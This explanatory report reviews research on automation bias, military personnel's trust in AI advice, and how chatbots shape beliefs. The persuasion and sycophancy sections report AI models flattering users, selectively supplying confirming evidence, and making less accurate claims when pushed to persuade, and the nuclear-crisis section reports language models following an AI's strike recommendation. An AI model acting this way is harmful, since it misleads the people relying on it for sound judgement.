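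Howard and colleagues also tested an earlier suggestion that labels draw people's attention away from the faces. Volunteers with labels told matching pairs from mismatched ones about as well as volunteers without them, which suggests that the labels did not distract them. The labels did change how much resemblance volunteers required before they would call two photographs the same person. In Skitka's first experiment, by contrast, people who had the aid missed events that others noticed. Telling a border officer to look harder may not help if she is already looking and the word "match" has lowered her standard.

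It can be reasonable to lower that standard. If labels are usually right, a "same person" label is evidence of a match, and an officer should need less resemblance to conclude that the faces match. The volunteers made mistakes because the labels were worthless and they had no way of knowing it. The volunteers also needed the labels more when pairs were harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that an algorithm's decision influenced people more when the faces were masked.

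Hua and colleagues studied time pressure by showing 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Each person gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated system and answered again. The system was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and the instructions gave this figure. People switched between "same" and "different" on 17.7 per cent of pairs shown for two seconds and 14.8 per cent of those shown for ten. An earlier version of the experiment, with faces that proved easier to match, found no significant effect of time pressure.

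The system raised people's overall accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. But on pairs the system got wrong, people became less accurate after seeing its verdict. The relative drop was 44 per cent after two seconds' viewing and 31 per cent after ten, but the system made only two mistakes at each speed, and the difference could have been due to chance. People also rejected many correct verdicts, and would have been right 92.3 per cent of the time if they had accepted every verdict.

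A similarity score can give users more information than a simple verdict. Mueller and colleagues used a real face recognition system that made no mistakes on the faces in their study, and told participants that it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar tests. Some participants saw only "match" or "mismatch", while others saw a score for how similar the faces were. The two groups were equally accurate, and nobody equalled the system's perfect score, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs.

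### Wrongful arrests

Police officers often use face recognition to search a large database for the faces most like a suspect's, so even a wrong result will resemble him, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Mueller and colleagues also cite evidence that people and software tend to find the same pairs of faces difficult. Human checks are therefore least reliable in many of the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong.

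In April 2025, police in New York arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after software listed him as a possible match for a man in a grainy video. According to the *New York Times*, Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. She still picked his photograph from a line-up, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Police in Detroit had made a similar mistake in January 2020, when they arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. The person who picked out his photograph had seen the thief only in the shop's video.

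In both cases the police could say that a person had confirmed the match. But the witness chose from a set of photographs that included one the software had picked because it resembled the suspect, so the confirmation was not independent of the software. In New York, officers could have checked Williams's height and weight against the description. Such cases show how a wrong match can survive a human check, but not how often this happens, because the public rarely hears about the wrong matches that officers reject.

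### A false warning of nuclear attack

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis in which 113 people faced a similar situation. They read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

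One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Tao had written the assessments to suit the experiment. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One of the two AI groups saw sensible assessments in all four crises, while the other saw one that was absurdly high for a crisis that was plainly low in risk.

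In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest high risk, but the AI gave a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people who had seen only sensible assessments from the AI, 31.4 per cent launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen it fail earlier. These percentages fit launches by 11 of 35, three of 34 and four of 44 people.

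The AI based its assessment only on indicators that participants could also read, so it gave them no new facts. This makes their deference harder to defend than that of Holbrook's participants, who might have thought the robot had seen something they missed. But participants in the nuclear scenario had at most about four seconds to read each indicator, and less if they left time to decide. Someone who cannot study all the data may reasonably give weight to a summary that has been right four times, although four correct results are weak evidence for launching a nuclear strike.

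The experiment has serious limits as a guide to nuclear command. It was run online, 68 per cent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and the main result rests on a single crisis and a difference of a few people. Tao did not include a group that received the same warning from a human analyst. Since Howard's volunteers followed human and computer labels equally, a human warning might have produced just as many launches. Tao notes that the effect could be smaller in reality because leaders might think much harder about a real strike than about a survey question. It could also be larger, because they would be under greater stress, with far more data to absorb and perhaps years of good experience with the system.

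Tao gave the same exercise to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Neither model launched in the fifth crisis without the AI assessment. When they saw that assessment after four sensible ones, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. If a commander asks one model to review another's warning, the second model's agreement may therefore add no evidence unless it works from the data without seeing the first model's conclusion.

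### Accepting a chatbot's answer

Recent research on chatbots comes mostly from medicine, where experts can judge whether an answer is right. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised study of physicians who used an advanced language model to help them diagnose patients. The physicians showed significant automation bias, and the model swayed their reasoning even when its answers were wrong.

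*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and less mentally burdened, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one or kept a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. People usually decide whether to check an answer by how sure they feel, so a tool that makes them surer when they are wrong removes their main reason to check.

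An intelligence officer using a chatbot may be at greater risk than these clinicians, who can often examine the patient again and sometimes learn what the illness was.

### When it makes sense not to check

People who stop checking are not always making a mistake. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that when people do worse with a computer's help, the cause may be the complicated way they make decisions under uncertainty, even though "complacency" often seems the natural explanation. How people use the computer's help depends on the case, their own skill and the machine's design.

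Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example in which offloading makes a task safer. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an American aircraft carrier, the pilot must keep her hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft more reliably than a pilot can, and her corrections would make a crash more likely. Under the manual, she must still monitor the launch closely while the computer has control.

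Whether to check a particular output depends on four quantities. Let e be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the mistake in time, C the harm that the mistake would do and k the cost of the check, including whatever else the person could have done with the time. A check is worth making when

e × d × C > k

If the software mislabels one track in a thousand and a check catches eight mistakes in ten, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would do more than 1,250 times as much harm as taking up the analyst's time. A label that could send a missile at an airliner easily meets this condition if she has ten seconds to spare. A label on a distant track that nobody intends to fire on probably does not, and she may do more good by watching something else. During a raid, a ten-second delay could lead to deaths, so the harm from checking may also be very large.

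The formula doesn't account for the mistakes that a check can add. In Hua's experiment, people who reviewed the system's verdicts rejected so many correct ones that they would have done better to accept them all. An armed force that requires a human check should therefore find out whether the people doing it correct more mistakes than they add.

The analyst also has to know the error rate, e, for the kind of track in front of her, not just the average rate. Once she stops checking, she stops learning how often the labels are wrong. If better decoys raise the error rate from one in a thousand to one in twenty, each check becomes worth 50 times as much, but she will have no way of noticing the change.

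## What experiments with soldiers and officers have found

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public. An air-defence analyst has trained for her job and expects to answer for her mistakes. That could make her check the software more carefully than Skitka's students did, or accept it more readily because the air force issued it. Few researchers have tested military personnel on such decisions, and two of the main results seem to conflict. American cadets accepted fewer of a machine's mistakes than civilians did, which suggests that they used its advice well. Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when a machine recommended them than when an officer did, which suggests that they trusted the machine too little.

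### A little knowledge of AI

The cadets' task came from an earlier survey of the public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's military aircraft from the enemy's. The countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants judged each aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then did ten timed rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft and some of its features were hidden.

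In eight of every nine timed rounds, on average, participants gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who know nothing about AI may be wary of it, and experts should know when to question it. The researchers measured each person's background in AI with an index from 0 to 1 that combined a short quiz, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and their experience with programming and AI products.

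The results roughly followed the expected pattern. When the advice came from the algorithm, people with the lowest scores changed their answers an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. For familiarity with AI alone, the figures were 19, 29 and 22 per cent, in the same order.

The rise is better supported than the fall. The estimates come from an equation that allows the curve only one bend. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but roughly three-quarters of people scored below 0.31. The equation gives 16 per cent only for a score of 1. For the highest score anyone reached, about 0.9, it gives about 19 per cent, which is close to the figure for complete newcomers. The simple averages also rise and then fall, but they peak at a score of about 0.2. There were also few experts, since only 25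 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

The curve also doesn't show who relied on AI too much, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A group that switched more often may have accepted more good corrections as well as more bad ones. Most participants also had little reason to stick with their first answers. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had little to lose by following an adviser that might be able to tell the aircraft apart.

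People switched one to two percentage points more often when the researchers described the adviser, human or algorithm, as thoroughly tested. They followed the human most among thoroughly tested advisers, but the algorithm most among those still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an algorithm still in testing to an analyst who might be prone to human error.

### Cadets and civilians

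In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to West Point cadets. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny bonus towards their marks, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The researchers counted mistakes only in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer from what was visible. They recorded automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice, and algorithm aversion when someone rejected its correct advice.

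| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The predicted error rates in the last row are about twice the rates in the second because the researchers divided by different totals. The cadets' 3.9 per cent is 20 mistakes out of 516 rounds. But about half of those rounds had correct advice, which can't lead anyone into a mistake. In the 258 or so rounds with wrong advice, the cadets' error rate was 7.8 per cent. The civilians made 143 mistakes in about 796 such rounds, or 18 per cent.

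The predictions are close to these figures because the statistical model behind them used only rounds with wrong advice. The model also adjusted for people's practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap: 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians. The higher figures are more useful to a commander because they estimate how often a wrong recommendation will mislead someone.

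The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of getting AI advice in each, they would have received it about 524 times. That is so close to 516 that the count seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, received matching advice and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. This would explain why both groups scored a little under 50 per cent, since the advice was correct in about half the rounds and most people kept their answers.

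Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were as averse to good advice as civilians, but the cadets may have used it better. The algorithm was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, and they changed their answer in about 29 of these. If their first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were during practice, about 59 needed correcting and the cadets corrected about half. Civilians changed their answer in about 78 of some 796 such rounds. If their first answers were right 52 per cent of the time, as during practice, about 380 needed correcting and they corrected about a fifth. These are rough estimates, because people may have done better or worse in the timed rounds than during practice. But they show that two groups with similar rates of "aversion" could differ greatly in how they used correct advice.

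The practice scores suggest that the cadets may also have made fewer mistakes because many civilians were guessing, and people who are guessing are easy to sway. The cadets were right about three-quarters of the time in practice, while the civilians did hardly better than chance, even with no time limit. Many civilians may not have understood the task or tried hard. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect the public to differ on this task from people who do such work. The difference in mistakes between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice attempts are a crude measure of skill or effort.

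Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' results, though they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets knew more about AI, scoring 0.41 on the background index compared with 0.25 for the civilians. But in the statistical model, people's scores weren't significantly linked to how often they followed wrong advice.

The earlier curve doesn't clearly predict the cadets' results either. An average of 0.41 is past the peak of the simple averages, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but almost exactly where the fitted equation predicts the most switching. The two papers calculate the index slightly differently, so the comparison is rough.

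The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians' rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates, but the cadets' rate is still much lower, at 14 per cent compared with 23 per cent for civilians.) In this experiment the description was unrelated to the advice's accuracy, which the researchers set at random. In service, a good test record is usually evidence that a system works, provided that the tests resembled the conditions in which it is used.

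Cadets and civilians scored almost the same for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a questionnaire about trust would not have predicted these differences. But their opinions of AI differed. Cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and also more worried that it was dangerous. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points.

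### A replica of a real targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied a decision much closer to the ones that worry critics of military AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they reconstructed the interface and functions of a real military targeting system. They used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*.

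The Minerva Center's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project's design. Participants receive intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts and assess it. The researchers wanted to know which source people would defer to more. Personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or to human analysts because they worry about AI's limits and about who would be accountable for a mistake.

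Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property, but it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, and adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

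Only the second experiment seems to have given participants the detailed information. A reader who commented on Schneier's post said that experiment's scenarios included three points of source data. If so, the evidence that detail closed the gap depends partly on comparing two experiments whose participants may have differed in other ways. An army would also want to know whether the gap closed because people approved more of the machine's strikes or fewer of the officers', since that would affect whether the total number of strikes rose or fell.

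According to the abstract, trust in the system also varied with individual predispositions. The same reader listed three traits that went with approving more strikes: a desire for revenge on the enemy, conservative politics and being male. Two officers shown the same information could therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the software.

### What senior officers say they would trust

Senior officers may decide whether their forces adopt such systems. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where the US military sends officers who may become generals and admirals. Lushenko writes in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that nearly 100 officers took part in the survey and gave more than 800 ratings in total.

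This was a conjoint survey, like the one Kreps and colleagues gave to the American public. In October 2023 each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. Nine features varied at random, including what the technology was for, how precise it was, how much control humans kept, how many civilians it harmed and how many soldiers it saved. The officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25 and a neutral answer equals 0.5.

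| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Heavy civilian casualties lowered trust by about one and a quarter steps on the original scale, while none of the other changes in the table moved it by as much as half a step. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered officers' trust by a further 0.12. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether an enemy or an ally had also adopted it.

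Lushenko presents these results as evidence against the view that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The officers did distinguish between systems, but their average trust rating was above neutral in most conditions, including 0.59 for both fully autonomous systems and the least precise ones. It fell to 0.47, just below neutral, at the highest level of civilian casualties.

The officers may have been rating more than whether the system would work. Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But the scenarios included how many civilians the system had harmed, so officers who gave low ratings after heavy casualties could have been expressing moral disapproval of a weapon that worked as designed. One officer was prepared to accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. That is a judgment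 about which casualties are acceptable, so it has more to do with moral trust than with performance trust.

Officers may also trust regulated technology partly for moral reasons. Average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with American regulation, so officers seem to have cared mainly that somebody regulated the technology. Lushenko suggests that regulation might also spread the blame for unintended harm, which would give commanders a more self-interested reason to favor it.

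The survey is weaker evidence about decisions in the war room, though Lushenko frames it as a study of them. Its scenarios describe army units using a new technology in a war, with casualties as one of the results, rather than software advising a president or a general on whether to fight. In the Modern War Institute article, Lushenko presents the same answers as evidence about partnering with machines on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at both levels, but the survey doesn't test this.

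In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students across the United States to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the war college officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This does not contradict the finding that West Point cadets were more careful, because Kahn and colleagues compared them with civilians of about the same age, not with senior officers.

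### Two meanings of aversion

Much of the apparent conflict between these results arises because "algorithm aversion" has two meanings. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets' use of advice with its quality, while Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky compared people's response to a machine with their response to an officer.

The cadets were no more averse to an algorithm than to a person. They changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time on an algorithm's advice and 6.1 per cent of the time on a human analyst's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The civilians' rates were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Logg and colleagues found that people in many experiments give too little weight to advice from anyone, so a cadet who ignores a correct algorithm may be sure of her own answer rather than distrustful of the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate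 the two.

The Israeli personnel gave more weight to a human officer than to the machine, but it is much less clear that they gave the machine too little. Rejecting correct advice about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile is a mistake, but refusing to approve a strike is not necessarily one. As Shereshevsky explains, the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons. The law also forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage. People who hesitated most when many civilians were at risk may have shown good judgement.

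Officers can approve a machine's proposed strikes less often than a human's and still show severe automation bias. Suppose two groups of officers each review the same 100 proposed strikes, of which 80 are justified and 20 are not. One group believes the proposals come from an intelligence officer, and the other believes they come from a machine.

| | Officer's word | Machine's word |
|---|---|---|
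| Justified strikes approved, out of 80 | 78 | 72 |
| Unjustified strikes approved, out of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| All strikes approved, out of 100 | 96 | 86 |

Reviewers who believed a machine had proposed the strikes approved ten fewer than the other group. They refused six more justified strikes and four more unjustified ones, so their extra caution reduced harm overall if an unjustified strike does more than one and a half times as much harm as a missed opportunity. The totals alone would suggest aversion to the machine, but these reviewers also accepted 14 of its 20 wrong recommendations. If they could have seen from the evidence that these were wrong, that is a far higher rate of automation bias than Kahn and colleagues found in either of their groups.

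The Israeli result is therefore strong evidence against the common fear that military personnel will defer to a machine more than to a person. But comparing approval rates can't show whether they accept a machine's wrong recommendations. To test that, researchers would have to include strikes that were clearly wrong on the evidence shown and count how many people approved them. They would also need a group that saw the same evidence without a recommendation, to measure how many mistakes the recommendation added. The easier rounds of the aircraft test meet the first condition because the right answer was visible, but the test doesn't fully meet the second because participants had no chance to reconsider in the rounds without advice.

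Definitions don't fully explain the results, because the cadets treated humans and algorithms alike and the Israeli personnel did not. Earlier research by Logg and colleagues suggests that the Israeli personnel would have favoured the machine, because the alternative was another person's information rather than their own judgement.

One possible reason is that the human source was an intelligence officer, whom military personnel have more reason to respect than the anonymous strangers in Logg's experiments. The kind of decision may also matter, since the Israeli participants were deciding whether to kill, while the cadets were only labelling aircraft. Civilian casualties affected the war college officers' trust much more than precision did, and the gap among the Israeli participants was clearest when many civilians were at risk. Both results fit the idea that people hold machines to a stricter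 standard when a decision is clearly a moral one. This second explanation remains a guess, because no experiment has yet given the same soldiers both kinds of decision.

Holbrook's participants did choose whether to fire, and they mostly followed the robot, but they had little other information. The Israeli personnel at least had a description of the target to judge.

### What short surveys can miss

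The comparison between cadets and civilians has several weaknesses besides the difference in practice scores. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft by its wings doesn't depend on technical knowledge. That is true of the first answer, but less true of the decision to accept an algorithm's correction. All the cadets were at an American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were 72 per cent male and the civilians 43 per cent, though the model adjusted for sex. Fewer than half of the cadets who received the email took part, and those who did may have been more interested in AI or more conscientious than the rest.

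The cadets had little at stake. They typically finished in 12 minutes, and their reward was worth 0.1 per cent of the course marks. It is hard to say how real danger would change the results. It might make officers check more carefully or leave them too frightened to check properly. Stress doesn't always make people rely on the machine, since the crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 were under stress when they rejected a correct identification.

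People may also behave more carefully when they know that researchers will read their answers. Another reader of Schneier's post raised this possibility about the Israeli study, because its findings seemed hard to reconcile with press reports that operators in Gaza had approved targets within seconds. An officer who suspects that a survey is about blind trust in AI can easily answer cautiously, but she may not have time to be as careful on a night when dozens of targets are waiting.

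None of these studies measured errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues say that their design could not detect them because participants always gave an answer before receiving advice. In the Israeli experiments, participants judged targets already presented to them, so they had no chance to miss one that the system had overlooked. Omissions were common among Skitka's students, which suggests that this gap in the military evidence is serious.

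The studies were also too short to show how habits form. West Point cadets had ten timed rounds with several different advisers and got no feedback on whether each one had been right. A crew who have used one system for six months and nearly always found it right may have let their checking lapse, as people do with any reliable machine, even if all of them would have done well in a survey on their first day.

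Armed forces could test this by borrowing the airports' method of inserting fictional threats. An air force could occasionally show crews a wrong label during long training exercises, along with evidence that it was wrong, and record how many noticed the error in the first week and in the sixth month.

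## How conversation with an AI shapes what people prefer

There is no single correct plan, so an air force cannot test its crews with a wrong plan the way it can with a wrong label. A commander who asks a chatbot how to protect a convoy must weigh speed against the risk to the drivers, and he may form his preference between them while he is deciding.

### Preferences formed while choosing

In a 1971 study, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet gave a good chance of a small prize, and the other gave a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A person with a fixed ranking of the two would not do this. One explanation is that people think more about the chance of winning when they choose and more about the prize when they set a price, so the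 form of the question helps to create the preference.

Some preferences are much firmer than others. The commander already knew that he wanted the drivers to live, but he probably had no settled view of how many hours' delay a slightly safer road was worth. He may answer differently if a chatbot asks which of two roads he prefers than if it asks how long he is willing to wait. A menu of military options can influence him in the same way.

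A conversation might change what the commander believes, for example by convincing him that the mountain road is mined. It might change his goals, so that he cares more about arriving on time and less about the drivers. Or it might change only his choice, because the chatbot has already drafted the order for one road and he is tired. His staff can check a new belief against the facts, but a changed goal is harder to detect because he will judge his decision by the new goal and approve of the decision.

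*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with a chatbot, looked for harmful changes of all these kinds. Some users adopted false beliefs that the chatbot endorsed and acted on them, for example by filing documents or ending relationships. Others later regretted sending messages that the chatbot had drafted. The researchers found no cases in which users acted on distorted values. But people whose values have shifted have little reason to complain, and the researchers warn that this is weak evidence that there were none, because their method relied on users recognising the harm during the same conversation.

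### Persuasion by weight of facts

The largest experiments on persuasion mostly measure opinions about policy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average.

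Models moved opinion by 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points when told to provide facts and evidence. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

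*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits also changed the pace and length of the conversation, so this result does not prove that the claims made the AI persuasive. But the limits lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were more than their ratings of how well understood they felt.

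The people in these conversations were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. An officer who asks a chatbot to make the case for a plan could receive dozens of claims in 15 minutes, many more than she could check in that time.

People may agree more with a policy because they have learned something or because they now want something different. Since factual claims seem to matter so much, these experiments probably changed beliefs more than goals. Getting people to act seems to work differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared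 with a chat on a neutral topic.

The AI strategies that changed attitudes most differed from those that collected the most signatures. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition. Signing rose mainly among those who already did, so the AI seems to have persuaded many of them to act on a view they already held. An AI may likewise be able to talk an officer into carrying out a plan they already favour without changing their beliefs.

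### Writing with a slanted assistant

People's views can also shift when nobody is openly arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to favour one side.

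People who wrote with an AI assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for the side it favoured. Convenience was part of the reason, since the assistant had the most effect on those who finished quickly. But people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistant still influenced those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

The effect also appeared in a survey afterwards. Among people whose assistant had favoured social media, 45 per cent said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The average shift in opinion was 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, both small by the usual conventions. Few people noticed the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

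Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments fully explain the shift, because people's writing leaned toward the assistant's view from the first sentence. They suggest that people without firm views may work out what they think partly from what they have just written, though their experiment cannot show whether this is right. Their suggestion resembles Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding, because in both cases the task helps form the preference.

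Later work found a similar shift on topics on which people probably hold firmer views. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

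An intelligence officer might type "The most likely explanation for these movements is", and the software might suggest "preparation for an attack". If she accepts the phrase to save time, she then has to support it in the next sentence, and by the end of the page she may believe it.

### Agreement that hardens a view

Persuasive chatbots and slanted assistants push everyone towards the same position, whereas a sycophantic chatbot tends to push each user further towards her own. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. One version of the chatbot took the user's side about as readily as leading commercial models did, and the other did not.

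People who talked to the agreeable version of the AI rated themselves 25 per cent higher on being in the right (about one point on a seven-point scale) and 10 per cent lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (about half a point). In two further experiments with written scenarios, agreeable replies had similar effects whether they sounded warm or mechanical, and whether people thought they came from an AI or a person.

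One possible reason, according to an earlier version of the paper, is that the agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or how that person might see it. If an officer asks why a neighbouring state has moved its troops, a chatbot could similarly develop her explanation and leave out how the other government sees the move.

The experiment compared an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, so it shows that agreement matters, but not that people ended up more stubborn than if they had consulted no one.

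### An analyst tests a suspicion

Suppose an intelligence analyst has hundreds of details about troop movements near a border. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the troops are preparing for an attack and an 80 per cent chance that they are on an exercise. If an attack is coming, 60 per cent of the details will look like preparations for one. If it is an exercise, 40 per cent will look that way, because exercises resemble attacks.

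She tells a chatbot that she suspects an attack and asks it to test the idea. It replies with a detail that fits, such as a field hospital near the front. If it had picked the detail at random, this would be modest evidence, multiplying the odds of an attack by 60/40, or 1.5. She keeps asking, and each reply gives her another detail that fits. After ten details, she has multiplied the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total, and her estimate has risen from 20 to 94 per cent.

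But the chatbot was looking for details that fitted her idea. With hundreds to choose from, it could have found ten whether or not an attack was coming, so her estimate should still be 20 per cent. Ten details picked at random during an exercise would typically include four that suggested an attack and six that did not, which would have lowered her estimate to 10 per cent.

Every reply in this example is true, so checking each one against its source would not reveal the problem. Even a careful analyst with no vanity could be misled. Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a general version of this result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Suppose a perfectly rational person tells a chatbot her hypothesis, and it supplies examples that fit. If she takes them for a fair sample, she will grow more confident in the hypothesis without, on average, getting closer to the truth.

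The study tested this on 557 people with an old puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and between rounds it gave them another example that obeyed the rule. Many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the real rule, while 2, 8, 14 shows that the guess is wrong.

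| Examples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| The chatbot's own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random examples of the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

An ordinary chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had almost the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot, and became much less sure of themselves. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, so the last row is somewhat less certain. The difference in success between confirming and contradicting examples could have been due to chance.

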